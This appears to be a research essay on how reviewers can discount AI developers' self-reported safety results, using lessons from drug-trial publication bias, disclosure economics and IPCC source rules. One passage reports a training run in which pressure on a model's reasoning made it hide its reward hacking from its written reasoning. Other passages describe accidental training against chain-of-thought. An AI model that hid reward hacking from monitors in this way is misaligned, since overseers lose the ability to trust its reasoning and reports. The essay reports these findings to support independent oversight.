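Other outside evidence can help. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a series of meta-analyses that corrected observational studies for a 30% overestimate found in separate research on self-reporting. But it cites a warning that such evidence is generally scarce.

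Reviewers could start with benchmarks for which both a developer and an independent evaluator have published scores. Suppose that, across many such pairs, the differences had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and that chance alone would produce 4. The standard deviation from all other causes would be √(6² − 4²), or about 4.5 points. The average difference on well-known benchmarks is close to zero, so reviewers would correct developers' results almost entirely by giving them less weight, not by adjusting the scores. This correction might still be too small for a test of sabotage or weapons skills, because a company knows that outsiders will rerun a famous benchmark but can't rerun many of its internal tests.

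*Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* reports a test of how well experts can judge bias. Researchers took the trials with the highest and lowest estimated bias from each of a set of meta-analyses and asked assessors which of the two was more biased. In 68% of the pairs, the assessors judged them equally biased. When they did choose, their choices matched the data-based estimates 79% of the time on blinding and on whether staff could foresee a patient's treatment group, but only 59% of the time on how the trial generated its random sequence and 56% on missing data, where chance would give 50%. The data-based estimates were uncertain too, so not every disagreement was the assessors' mistake. Still, a reviewer should be wary of fine distinctions between one company's bias and another's.

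Turner and colleagues reply that reviewers make even stronger judgements when they exclude some studies and treat the rest as perfect. The arithmetic supports this, since pooling a developer's result at full weight means assuming that its bias is exactly zero, and excluding it amounts to assuming that its possible bias has an infinite spread. Both assumptions are guesses, and few reviewers would defend either if they had to write it down.

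A reviewer can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose a regulator will act if the new model's harm rate is more than 0.20 above the old one's. With an average understatement of 0.05, the pooled estimate passes 0.20 once the spread exceeds 0.05. The company and its critics then need to argue only about whether the developer's result could easily be off by more than 0.05, which is much easier to settle than whether the spread is 0.12 or 0.15.

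Reviewers must choose the bias figures before they compare the results. If a reviewer sees 0.10 from the developer and 0.30 from the independent team, and then decides that the developer understated the difference by 0.20, the reviewer has used the independent result twice, once as evidence and once to correct the developer's result. Turner and colleagues warn assessors not to base their ranges on a study's result. For politically sensitive decisions, they suggest having interested parties approve the assessors in advance and making the completed checklists public.

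### One good result out of five

Turner and colleagues did not cover publication bias and selective reporting, which they wanted reviewers to address first. Statistical corrections for entirely missing studies work poorly for developers' evidence, but Bayes' rule shows why it matters when a company chooses which result to publish.

Suppose a safe model gets a good result on a given test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If the company ran one test and would have published the result either way, a good result favours safety by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 to 1. A reader who began with even odds should then think the model 75% likely to be safe.

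If the company ran five independent tests and published one good result, the reader has learned only that at least one of the five went well. That would happen to nearly every safe model and to most unsafe ones:

(1 − 0.1⁵) / (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 1.00 / 0.83 ≈ 1.2.

The same document, with the same score, now raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 55%.

| What the company publishes | Odds in favour of safety |
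|---|---|
| Its only test, which went well | 3 to 1 |
| One good result out of two tests | 1.9 to 1 |
| One good result out of five tests | 1.2 to 1 |
| All five tests, four of them good | 11.6 to 1 |
| All five tests, three of them good | 0.55 to 1 |

A company with four good test results and one bad one would make a much stronger case for its model by publishing all five than by publishing only the best. But this works only if readers believe the company ran no other tests.

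Readers usually don't know how many tests there were. If one test and five tests seem equally likely, the reader should average the probabilities before dividing, which gives odds of about 1.7 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If all five would have given the same result, the odds stay at 3 to 1 no matter which one is reported. Real tests of one model fall between full independence and identical results.

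### What silence reveals

A reader can also learn something when a company publishes no result. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and a separate paper by the economist Sanford Grossman the same year showed that under certain conditions a seller can't gain by hiding bad news.

In a simple model, companies' safety test scores range from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and customers pay more when they expect a higher score. If no company published its score, customers would assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that the silent companies averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish, and customers can assume that any silent company scored 0.

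AI companies do not disclose a great deal of information, as the transparency index by Wan and colleagues showed. Unravelling requires several conditions, any of which can fail.

The audience must know that the company has a result. Suppose instead that customers see an 80% chance that the company ran the test. A silent company might then simply have nothing to report, so one with a poor score can hide among those that never tested. It will publish only if its score is higher than the score t that customers infer from silence:

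t = (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (t/100) × (t/2)) / (0.2 + 0.8 × t/100).

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company has run a safety test, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and customers know these odds but can't tell whether a silent company ran the test. Companies that score below about 31 then keep quiet, because customers treat silence as a score of 31 instead of zero. If the chance of a test is only 50%, the figure rises to 41. A company can therefore gain by leaving it unclear whether it ran a test, and a public register of planned tests would remove that advantage.

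Publishing must also do the company no harm. If publishing hurts a company as much as a drop of 10 points would, then in the first version of the example only companies that score above 20 will publish. An AI developer may face this kind of harm when the details of a weapons test could help an attacker or a competitor. Silence about the method of such a test is therefore only weak evidence, but silence about the score is more suspicious because a company can often release a number without the dangerous details.

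Readers have to be able to verify what a company publishes, since a good score means little if the company could have made it up. They also have to notice when a result is missing and become suspicious. Most customers don't check system cards against a list of expected tests, so a company may lose nothing by leaving one out. Reviewers and regulators can check, and a company that knows they will has more reason to publish.

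### Admissions

Courts have long treated a statement that harms the speaker as more believable than one that helps. The reason is again how much more likely the statement is to be made if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a company would announce an embarrassing accident in half of the cases where one happened, and in one in a thousand cases where none did. An announcement is then 500 times as likely if there was an accident as if there wasn't. If the same company would report a clean result for 95% of clean systems and 40% of faulty ones, perhaps because it stopped looking early, a clean report is only about 2.4 times as likely for a clean system as for a faulty one.

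Google published an unflattering finding about its own training in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking, which means using shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

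A reviewer has good reason to believe this, because Google is unlikely to invent evidence that its own training taught a model to hide its cheating, and the comparison run makes the explanation more convincing. Reviewers can also apply the finding beyond Google, since a model's clean reasoning may result from such training.

But the admission also served Google in some ways. The figures came from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they did not directly discredit anything the company sells. Publishing them could make Google look careful, and a reader who has just seen a company admit a problem may be more inclined to accept the reassuring results in the same document. A company can also admit a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one, or announce a fault that would have leaked anyway. Nothing suggests that Google did either, but a reviewer could not rule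 it out from the admission alone.

Developers often pair an admission with a reassurance, and reviewers need to assess the two separately. OpenAI disclosed that, in some training of recent models, automatic graders had been able to see the models' reasoning, and argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Reporting the accident went against OpenAI's interest, but it had an interest in claiming that the accident did no damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence for that claim from outside and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. That review is a better reason to accept the claim than OpenAI's honesty about the accident.

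Admitting an accident can count against a developer. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* criticises Anthropic for a similar accident that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and calls it at least the second such incident. The criticism is fair, since the accident makes that model's reasoning a less trustworthy guide to its intentions. But a reviewer who ranked companies by how many accidents they had admitted would give the top rank to a company that never checked for them. Such rankings would soon teach companies to stop mentioning accidents, much as Google's model learned to stop mentioning its hacks. Reviewers can avoid this by recording an accident against the model it affected and asking every other developer whether it has looked for the same problem.

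### Bias without a dishonest researcher

Scientists who work for companies often resent having their results discounted. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, quote three who called such distrust "seemingly illogical", since people in industry, government and universities come from the same institutions and have the same training. Holman and Bruner accept that individual researchers may be entirely honest, but argue that company money can still bias a whole field.

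Their main case is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s, researchers disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to measure deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second group. Its members published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard even among researchers without company funding. When Robert Winkle, who also supported the quick method, identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial published in 1989 showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

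Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him. To show that the funding needn't change anyone's mind, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers who choose between two treatments. The better one succeeds 50% of the time, and the other, which a company sells, succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method makes the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. They all share their data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there, most likely a productive researcher. The company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method makes its product look good enough.

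In the simulation, even modest company funding made the research community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, although no researcher was corrupt. Funding had no such effect when all researchers used the same unbiased method, because the company then had no differences in method to select from.

In the simulation, adding an independent funder could make things worse. A funder that supported the most productive researchers favoured those whom the company had already made productive. The community did much better when the funder ignored company-sponsored work in judging productivity. The simulation is too simple to predict how large these effects would be in a real field, and one drug disaster doesn't show how common they are. But the simulation does show that they can arise merely because researchers honestly disagree about methods and a sponsor can choose whom to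 fund.

In AI safety, researchers disagree about how to test for deception or measure the strength of a safeguard, and companies decide who gets early access to models, computing credits and jobs. If companies favoured people whose tests tend to produce reassuring results, those tests could become standard without anyone distorting their results. Discounting results by author would then miss the problem, because an academic with no company ties might use the same test and have their results given full weight. In the terms of the bias model, the developer and the independent team would share a bias, so their agreement would be less reassuring than it looked. Reviewers can check for this by grouping studies by method as well as by author and seeing whether the review's conclusion changes.

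## Medicine: checking company reports against trial data

Reviewers who discount a company's results usually have to guess how biased those results are. For some drugs, researchers have measured the bias, because the manufacturer gave a regulator a fuller account of its trials than it published in journals.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application. The trial protocol must specify the methods of analysis in advance. After the trial, the company must report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. Journals have no such requirements, so a company can choose which trials to submit to them, if any.

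Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with journal articles. The files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The team looked for an article on each trial and, if it found none, asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter. Erick Turner, the first author, had reviewed drugs for the FDA and is not the Turner who led the work on bias modelling.

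| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

Eleven articles presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. In each, the main result named in the protocol was not statistically significant, and the article emphasized another result that was. Nine left out the main result altogether. Comparing the article with the protocol reveals such a switch, but peer reviewers can't do that if they see only the manuscript.

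The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, an exaggeration of 32%. The FDA's results for the published trials averaged 0.37. Missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for about 0.04. A reviewer who found every missing trial but trusted the published articles would have removed only part of the exaggeration.

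The drugs did work, since each of the 12 beat placebo in the full data. Turner and colleagues slightly overcounted the unpublished trials because they ignored articles that covered several trials at once. They also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them. AI companies publish their own system cards, so if a result is missing from one, the company left it out.

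The unpublished trials had a median of 146 patients, almost as many as the published trials' 153, so a funnel plot would have been a poor way to find the gap. The FDA's list of trials revealed it without any statistics.

### What registration changed

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately. Of the other 15, they reported seven accurately (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs), and six never appeared in a journal. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article, which departed from the plan for handling patients who dropped out and reached a positive result.

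The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05 (0.29 in journals, 0.24 in FDA data). It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. But the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so that comparison leaves out many of the results a company might want to hide.

Trial registration probably helped. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law then made registration and the reporting of results compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have had some effect. Enforcement has been weak. By 2022, companies and universities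 had incurred more than $5 billion in fines that the government had not collected, and many journals still published trials registered late or not at all.

The editors could act without a law because drug companies wanted their articles in those journals. An AI conference would have less leverage, because developers publish most of their safety results elsewhere.

### Reboxetine

Pfizer's antidepressant reboxetine had been on sale in Britain and Germany since 1997, and several reviews had concluded that it worked better than placebo. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments for the public health insurance system, asked Pfizer for a list of all its trials of the drug and their clinical study reports. A clinical study report is a company's full account of one trial, written for regulators. It includes the protocol, analysis plan and complete tables of results, and can run to thousands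 of pages.

Pfizer did not supply a complete list of trials. IQWiG worked out from other publications that at least 16 trials had included about 4,600 patients, and that it had no data on almost two-thirds of those patients. It said in a preliminary report that it could not assess the drug. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing reports, under what IQWiG's *Law must prescribe obligation to publish all clinical trials* (2010) called "massive public pressure".

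Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, analysed 13 of the trials, with 4,098 patients. Journals had never published the data on 74% of these patients. The table shows how many patients recovered from their depression in the trials that compared reboxetine with placebo.

| Evidence | Reboxetine | Placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one published trial with this result | 60 of 126 (48%) | 34 of 128 (27%) | 2.51 |
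| All seven trials with this result | 455 of 1,064 (43%) | 413 of 1,058 (39%) | 1.17 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.51) |

The odds ratio was 2.51 in the published data and 1.17 in the full data, so the published figure was about 2.15 times as large. In the full data, reboxetine was not significantly better than placebo and was worse than the common antidepressants it was meant to compete with. About 12% of patients on reboxetine quit because of side effects, compared with 6% on placebo.

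Eyding and colleagues rated the general conduct of 12 of the 13 trials, including all the unpublished ones, as having a low risk of bias. The exception was the published trial in the table. They had only an addendum to its study report and could not establish how the company had assigned patients to treatments. A reviewer who excluded unpublished trials to keep quality high would have kept the least reliable evidence about recovery and discarded the rest.

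According to Pharmafile's *Researchers unearth Pfizer's buried data*, a Pfizer spokesman replied that the company disclosed its results to regulators around the world. But IQWiG says the German regulator could not consider all of these trials when it approved the drug. US regulators rejected a later application.

IQWiG would use Pfizer's unpublished data only if the company listed every trial it had sponsored, supplied full documents for those IQWiG selected, and let IQWiG publish the results. Without these conditions, Pfizer could have supplied only the trials that suited it. A reviewer who asks an AI developer for unpublished tests runs the same risk and could set the same conditions.

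### Tamiflu

Governments bought the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) largely to prevent hospital admissions and complications such as pneumonia. According to The BMJ, the United States spent $1.3 billion on its stockpile and the United Kingdom £424 million. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most of the claims about complications to a single 2003 article, which pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA knew of the same trials and concluded that they had not shown any such benefit. It required Roche to state this on the label and cited the company for claiming otherwise, but other US agencies still repeated the claims.

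Doshi and colleagues were updating Cochrane's review of the drug and wanted the study reports behind the article. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full reports for the ten trials "within the coming days". It supplied about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total, and over the next year and a half gave various reasons for withholding the rest. It said that another group was already doing a similar analysis, that the reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement, that some of them lacked objectivity, and finally that they had all the detail they needed. The agreement would have obliged the reviewers to keep even its existence secret.

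The reviewers obtained tens of thousands of further pages from the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator. They learned of serious side effects in trials whose published articles had reported none, and of trials they had not known about. The regulator itself lacked the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

By 2014 the reviewers had 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in about one extra patient in 22. It seemed to reduce pneumonia, but mainly in trials that relied on patients'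 own reports. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant.

The study reports also let outsiders see faults in the trials. Half of the Tamiflu trials did not report clearly enough how they had assigned patients, and in 11 the placebo did not look identical to the drug. The study reports were also hard to use. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Tamiflu*, praised the review but said that the reports were poor quality and that the reviewers had to make many assumptions.

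They did not end the argument either. Pharmafile reported that Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate". *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by Roche, which also found that the drug shortened symptoms by about a day, but only in patients whose infection a laboratory had confirmed. The Cochrane team had analysed everyone in the trials, whether or not they had flu. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend the drug. But by then the two sides disagreed about which patients to count, and other researchers could check both answers.

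### Why the unreviewed documents were better

For these drugs, the companies' own unreviewed study reports were usually more informative than peer-reviewed journal articles. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) examined 101 industry trials for which IQWiG had full study reports. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of 1,080 outcomes that mattered to patients, compared with 23% for journal articles and 39% for articles and public registries together.

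Part of that gap exists because 36 of the trials had no journal article. But even published articles gave complete information on only 46% of 12 basic items about methods and results, compared with 90% for study reports, in an earlier IQWiG analysis described in *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

Several features of drug regulation explain this:

- The company has to write down its plan before the trial, so a regulator can see if it later drops a trial or changes the main outcome.
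- An international guideline fixes the contents of a study report, down to the tables and appendices, which makes an omission visible.
- The regulator has the raw data and can repeat the analysis. It can also send inspectors to hospitals to compare the data with patients' records.
- A false or incomplete report can cost the company its approval, or land it in court.

Legal pressure has also given people outside the regulators access to company files. GlaxoSmithKline agreed in a 2004 lawsuit to post details of all its trials online. Doshi and colleagues credit this kind of disclosure with helping to reveal the heart risks of the company's diabetes drug Avandia. It also allowed Sugarman, Loree and colleagues to analyse every trial the company had sponsored of its antidepressant paroxetine (*The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, 2014).

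The companies had as much interest in a good result when they wrote for the FDA as when they wrote for a journal, but they had less freedom to act on that interest. This may explain why Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials can pass the standard checks for bias and still favour the sponsor, since reviewers usually apply those checks to the published version.

### Ivermectin

An unreviewed document with none of these safeguards can be worthless, even when no company is involved. In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and colleagues claimed in a preprint that ivermectin, a cheap drug for parasites, had cut deaths from COVID-19 by 90%. Several teams included the preprint's totals in their meta-analyses. Andrew Hill and colleagues published one of these in a peer-reviewed journal in July 2021, estimating that ivermectin reduced deaths by 56%.

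Jack Lawrence, a student in London, had meanwhile noticed that parts of the preprint were plagiarised, and opened a password-protected file of its patient data. Some patients had died before the trial began, and many records seemed to be copies of others. The preprint server withdrew the paper that July. Hill and colleagues retracted their meta-analysis and published a new one, in which the survival benefit disappeared once they excluded suspect trials and those at high risk of bias.

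Hill's team had worked from summary figures, as most meta-analysts do, and a death rate looks the same whether it comes from real patients or copied rows of data. The meta-analysis's peer reviewers saw the same summaries, so their review didn't help. Preprint status was not the problem, since COVID-19 preprints generally changed little before journal publication. Financial interest was also a poor guide to which claims to trust. Merck, which manufactured ivermectin, stated in February 2021 that it saw no meaningful evidence that the drug worked against COVID-19, although it was also developing a rival treatment.

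### Asking for the rows behind the totals

Lawrence and four colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in September 2021 that reviewers of COVID-19 treatments should always request individual patient data, an anonymous file with a row for each patient. If a team refused, reviewers should rate its trial as high risk or leave it out.

The best evidence for this comes from John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, who checked 526 trials submitted to it. He found false data in 44% of the trials with individual patient data and in only 2% of the others. The journal had requested some of this data because it already suspected the trials, which accounts for some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of a 20-fold difference.

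A strict rule would also exclude honest teams that have lost their files or are not allowed to share them. Promises to share are also unreliable. Naudet and colleagues argue in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that the data-sharing plans journals require do not ensure that anyone shares data.

In 2021, Cochrane introduced a policy on "problematic studies", meaning studies that raise serious doubts about whether their data or findings can be trusted, even if no journal has retracted them. Reviewers must keep such a study out of the analysis while they seek an explanation. When a Cochrane team updated its ivermectin review in 2022, it dropped seven of the 14 trials in the previous version, six of them because they hadn't been registered in advance.

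Researchers led by Jack Wilkinson at the University of Manchester developed INSPECT-SR to help reviewers decide which trials deserve such doubts. Its checks fall into four groups: retractions and other notices about the study; its conduct, governance and transparency; its text and figures; and discrepancies in its results. The tool helps reviewers judge whether a trial happened as described, which they take for granted when they use RoB 2.

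Some checks of this kind need only arithmetic and would work on a system card. Suppose a company reports that a model refused 94.3% of 200 dangerous requests. In a single run, 188 refusals would give 94.0% and 189 would give 94.5%, so no whole number of refusals gives 94.3%. The company may legitimately have averaged several runs or given partial credit, but the reviewer can ask how it calculated the figure.

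### Which safeguards AI developers have

| Safeguard | Drug trials | AI developers' safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | The regulator receives the protocol first | No general register of planned tests |
| Fixed format | An international guideline | Voluntary standards such as STREAM |
| Legal liability | Loss of approval, fines and lawsuits | Some, but in most places no approval to lose |
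| Inspection | Regulators can check records at trial sites | Mostly by invitation, as with METR |
| Raw data | The regulator can repeat the analysis | Rarely available outside the company |

Laws have begun to provide a few of these checks for AI. California prohibits the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers and access to their general-purpose models.

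The most serious gap is probably that AI safety tests have no register. Turner and colleagues could use the FDA's list of antidepressant trials to count the unpublished ones, whereas the reviewers of reboxetine and Tamiflu first had to find out how many trials existed. Nobody outside an AI company can find out how many safety tests it has run. A system card is therefore more like the journal articles on antidepressants than like the FDA's files.

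AI evaluations produce a close equivalent of individual patient data. A developer's software normally records each prompt, the model's answer and the grade, so the company could give reviewers a file with a row for each attempt. The reviewers could then look for duplicated prompts, regrade a sample of answers and calculate their own standard errors. If the prompts are dangerous, a government institute could hold the file.

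Outsiders can often repeat a developer's test on a released AI model, whereas nobody can rerun a 1990s drug trial on the same patients. Reviewers therefore need full test records most for models that the developer uses only internally.

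## Environmental assessment: rules for unpublished and industry studies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments, much as a newer UN panel does for AI. Unlike drug regulators, which can order a company to hand over its trial records, the IPCC depends on what others make available, and much of that never appears in a journal. The IPCC tightened its rules on such sources after one of them led to its best-known mistake.

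### The Himalayan glaciers

In 2007 the IPCC's Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, called the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It also said they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, but they actually covered about 33,000. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) reports that, to be gone by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as in the previous four decades.

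The two areas seem to come from a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350. Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, writing for Yale Climate Connections (2010), found almost the same wording as the IPCC's in a 1999 article in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. The magazine had changed 2350 to 2035 and applied the figures to the Himalayas. The IPCC's table of shrinking glaciers also matched the magazine's, including an arithmetic error. Both tables gave a retreat of 135 metres a year instead of 23, the result of dividing 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121.

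The IPCC report cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, not the magazine. The WWF report gave the correct figure of 23 metres and did not include the figure of 500,000 square kilometres. WWF had taken the 2035 date from a *New Scientist* story about an unpublished study, but the study did not contain that date. Banerjee and Collins suspect that one author pasted in the magazine's text and another added the WWF citation later, when a reviewer complained that the section had only one reference.

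The IPCC's own reviewers had noticed problems. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the world's science academies that the UN and the IPCC had requested, examined the comments on the drafts. Six experts read the section in the first draft and made no substantive criticisms. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that glaciers could not both disappear and cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and did not change the text. Another reviewer cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of it. Review editors are supposed to make sure that authors deal with comments, but they did not insist on it here.

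Reviewers in the BMJ's experiments missed most of the planted errors. Here a reviewer found the contradiction, but nobody made the authors fix it. Banerjee and Collins found that the authors replied to eight comments by saying they had made revisions, but had not changed the text in five of those cases.

In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the authors had not applied its standards of evidence properly, but stood by its broader conclusion that mountain glaciers would keep shrinking. Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”* reports that the IPCC's next assessment projected Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 with 1.8°C of warming and by 68% with 3.7°C. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* described the glacier date as the only substantial error critics had found in the 938-page report.

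### What the IPCC now requires

Cogley and colleagues thought the authors could have avoided the error by concentrating on peer-reviewed work. The InterAcademy Council considered but rejected a journals-only rule because the IPCC would lose too much material. In the IPCC's 2001 assessment, journal articles made up 84% of the references on the physical climate, 59% of those on the effects of climate change and only 36% of those on ways to limit it. Authors writing about emissions need company reports, industry journals and figures from the International Energy Agency.

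The IPCC already required authors to assess unreviewed sources critically and mark them in the reference list, but the council found few marked sources in the 2007 reports. It recommended enforcing the rule, adding more specific guidance and listing which kinds of source were unacceptable.

The IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures the following year. As the IPCC (2018) sets them out, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists, a principle that a workshop report from the IPCC (2026) repeats. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions, under these rules:

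- The chapter team must review the quality and validity of every source before using it.
- If the public cannot obtain a source, the authors must give the IPCC a copy. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the IPCC keeps it after publication.
- Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information.
- Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications are not acceptable.

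The rule on magazines would have excluded *Down to Earth* but not the WWF report that the authors cited. Only the first rule, which requires someone to read the source and check where its claims come from, would have exposed the false date. The revised rules also put all sources in one reference list and do not require unreviewed sources to be marked, although the council had wanted to keep the marks.

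In a review of AI safety, the ban on blogs would again exclude METR's assessments, and the rule about copies would exclude evidence that a developer shows in confidence to a single evaluator, however good that evaluator is.

To check these sources, the IPCC's rules refer authors to the guidance in Stocker's *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (2010). Its eight questions include who funded the work, whether the author or publisher might have an agenda, and whether other sources agree. Another question, which is in neither AACODS nor the Garousi checklist, is why the information did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal. An AI developer might answer that journals are too slow or that the details are dangerous. A reviewer can test the first answer by checking whether the company submitted the work anywhere, and the second by checking whether it withheld only the dangerous parts.

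### Evidence and agreement

IPCC authors must also state how sure they are of each main finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the method. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings determine how they can express their certainty about the finding.

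| Evidence and agreement | What the authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A level of confidence or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A level of confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | The two ratings only |

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence, but no formula converts the ratings into a level. Confidence is distinct from probability, for which the IPCC has a separate scale where "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors must include a traceable account, a passage in the chapter explaining how they reached the judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that team members write down their own ratings before discussing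 them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

Rating evidence and agreement separately would help with developers' reports. Suppose five companies report that their filters block nearly every dangerous request, and all five tested them on the same public list. Agreement is high, but the evidence is limited, because a flaw in the list would affect every result. A regulator could see what is wrong and what to commission next from a rating of "limited evidence, high agreement", but not from "medium confidence".

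The system depends on authors using it carefully. The InterAcademy Council found that Working Group II had attached "high confidence" in 2007 to statements with little evidence and to statements too vague to refute. Readers also confuse the terms. The glacier paragraph's "very high" likelihood was not an official IPCC phrase, but the *Sunday Times* told readers it meant a probability above 90%. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that the IPCC has not updated the guidance since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

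### Two forms of grey literature

The IPCC assesses whole fields and does not usually carry out systematic reviews itself. A background paper from the IPCC (2026) lists the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence as the body that coordinates such reviews in environmental science, as Cochrane does in health. In its guidelines, the collaboration tells reviewers to search for grey literature as well as journal articles and to appraise a study's methods wherever the study appeared. It also recommends that, before the main search, reviewers make a test list of relevant documents they already know about, often with help from experts, and check whether their search finds them. If a search for AI developers' reports misses three of 20 known system cards, the reviewers should fix the search before relying on it.

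Neal Haddaway and Helen Bayliss distinguished two forms of grey literature in *Shades of grey* (2015), a short paper about conservation. One is file-drawer research, which academics carried out but never published, often because the results were dull. The other is practitioner research, such as a nature reserve's monitoring report, whose authors never meant it for a journal. Reviewers look for file-drawer research mainly to reduce publication bias, which Bartoš and colleagues found to be substantial in environmental science. They look for practitioner research because it covers things that academics haven't studied.

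AI developers publish system cards, which resemble practitioners' reports. They also run safety tests that they keep to themselves, and these belong in the file drawer of unpublished studies. Collecting every system card therefore fills gaps in coverage but may not reduce publication bias at all.

### Good Laboratory Practice and the Klimisch categories

Companies supply most of the safety tests on their own chemicals because they must legally prove that a pesticide or industrial chemical is safe enough to sell. In the 1970s, US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for many manufacturers, had been fabricating results. In response, the US government introduced rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted an international version in 1981.

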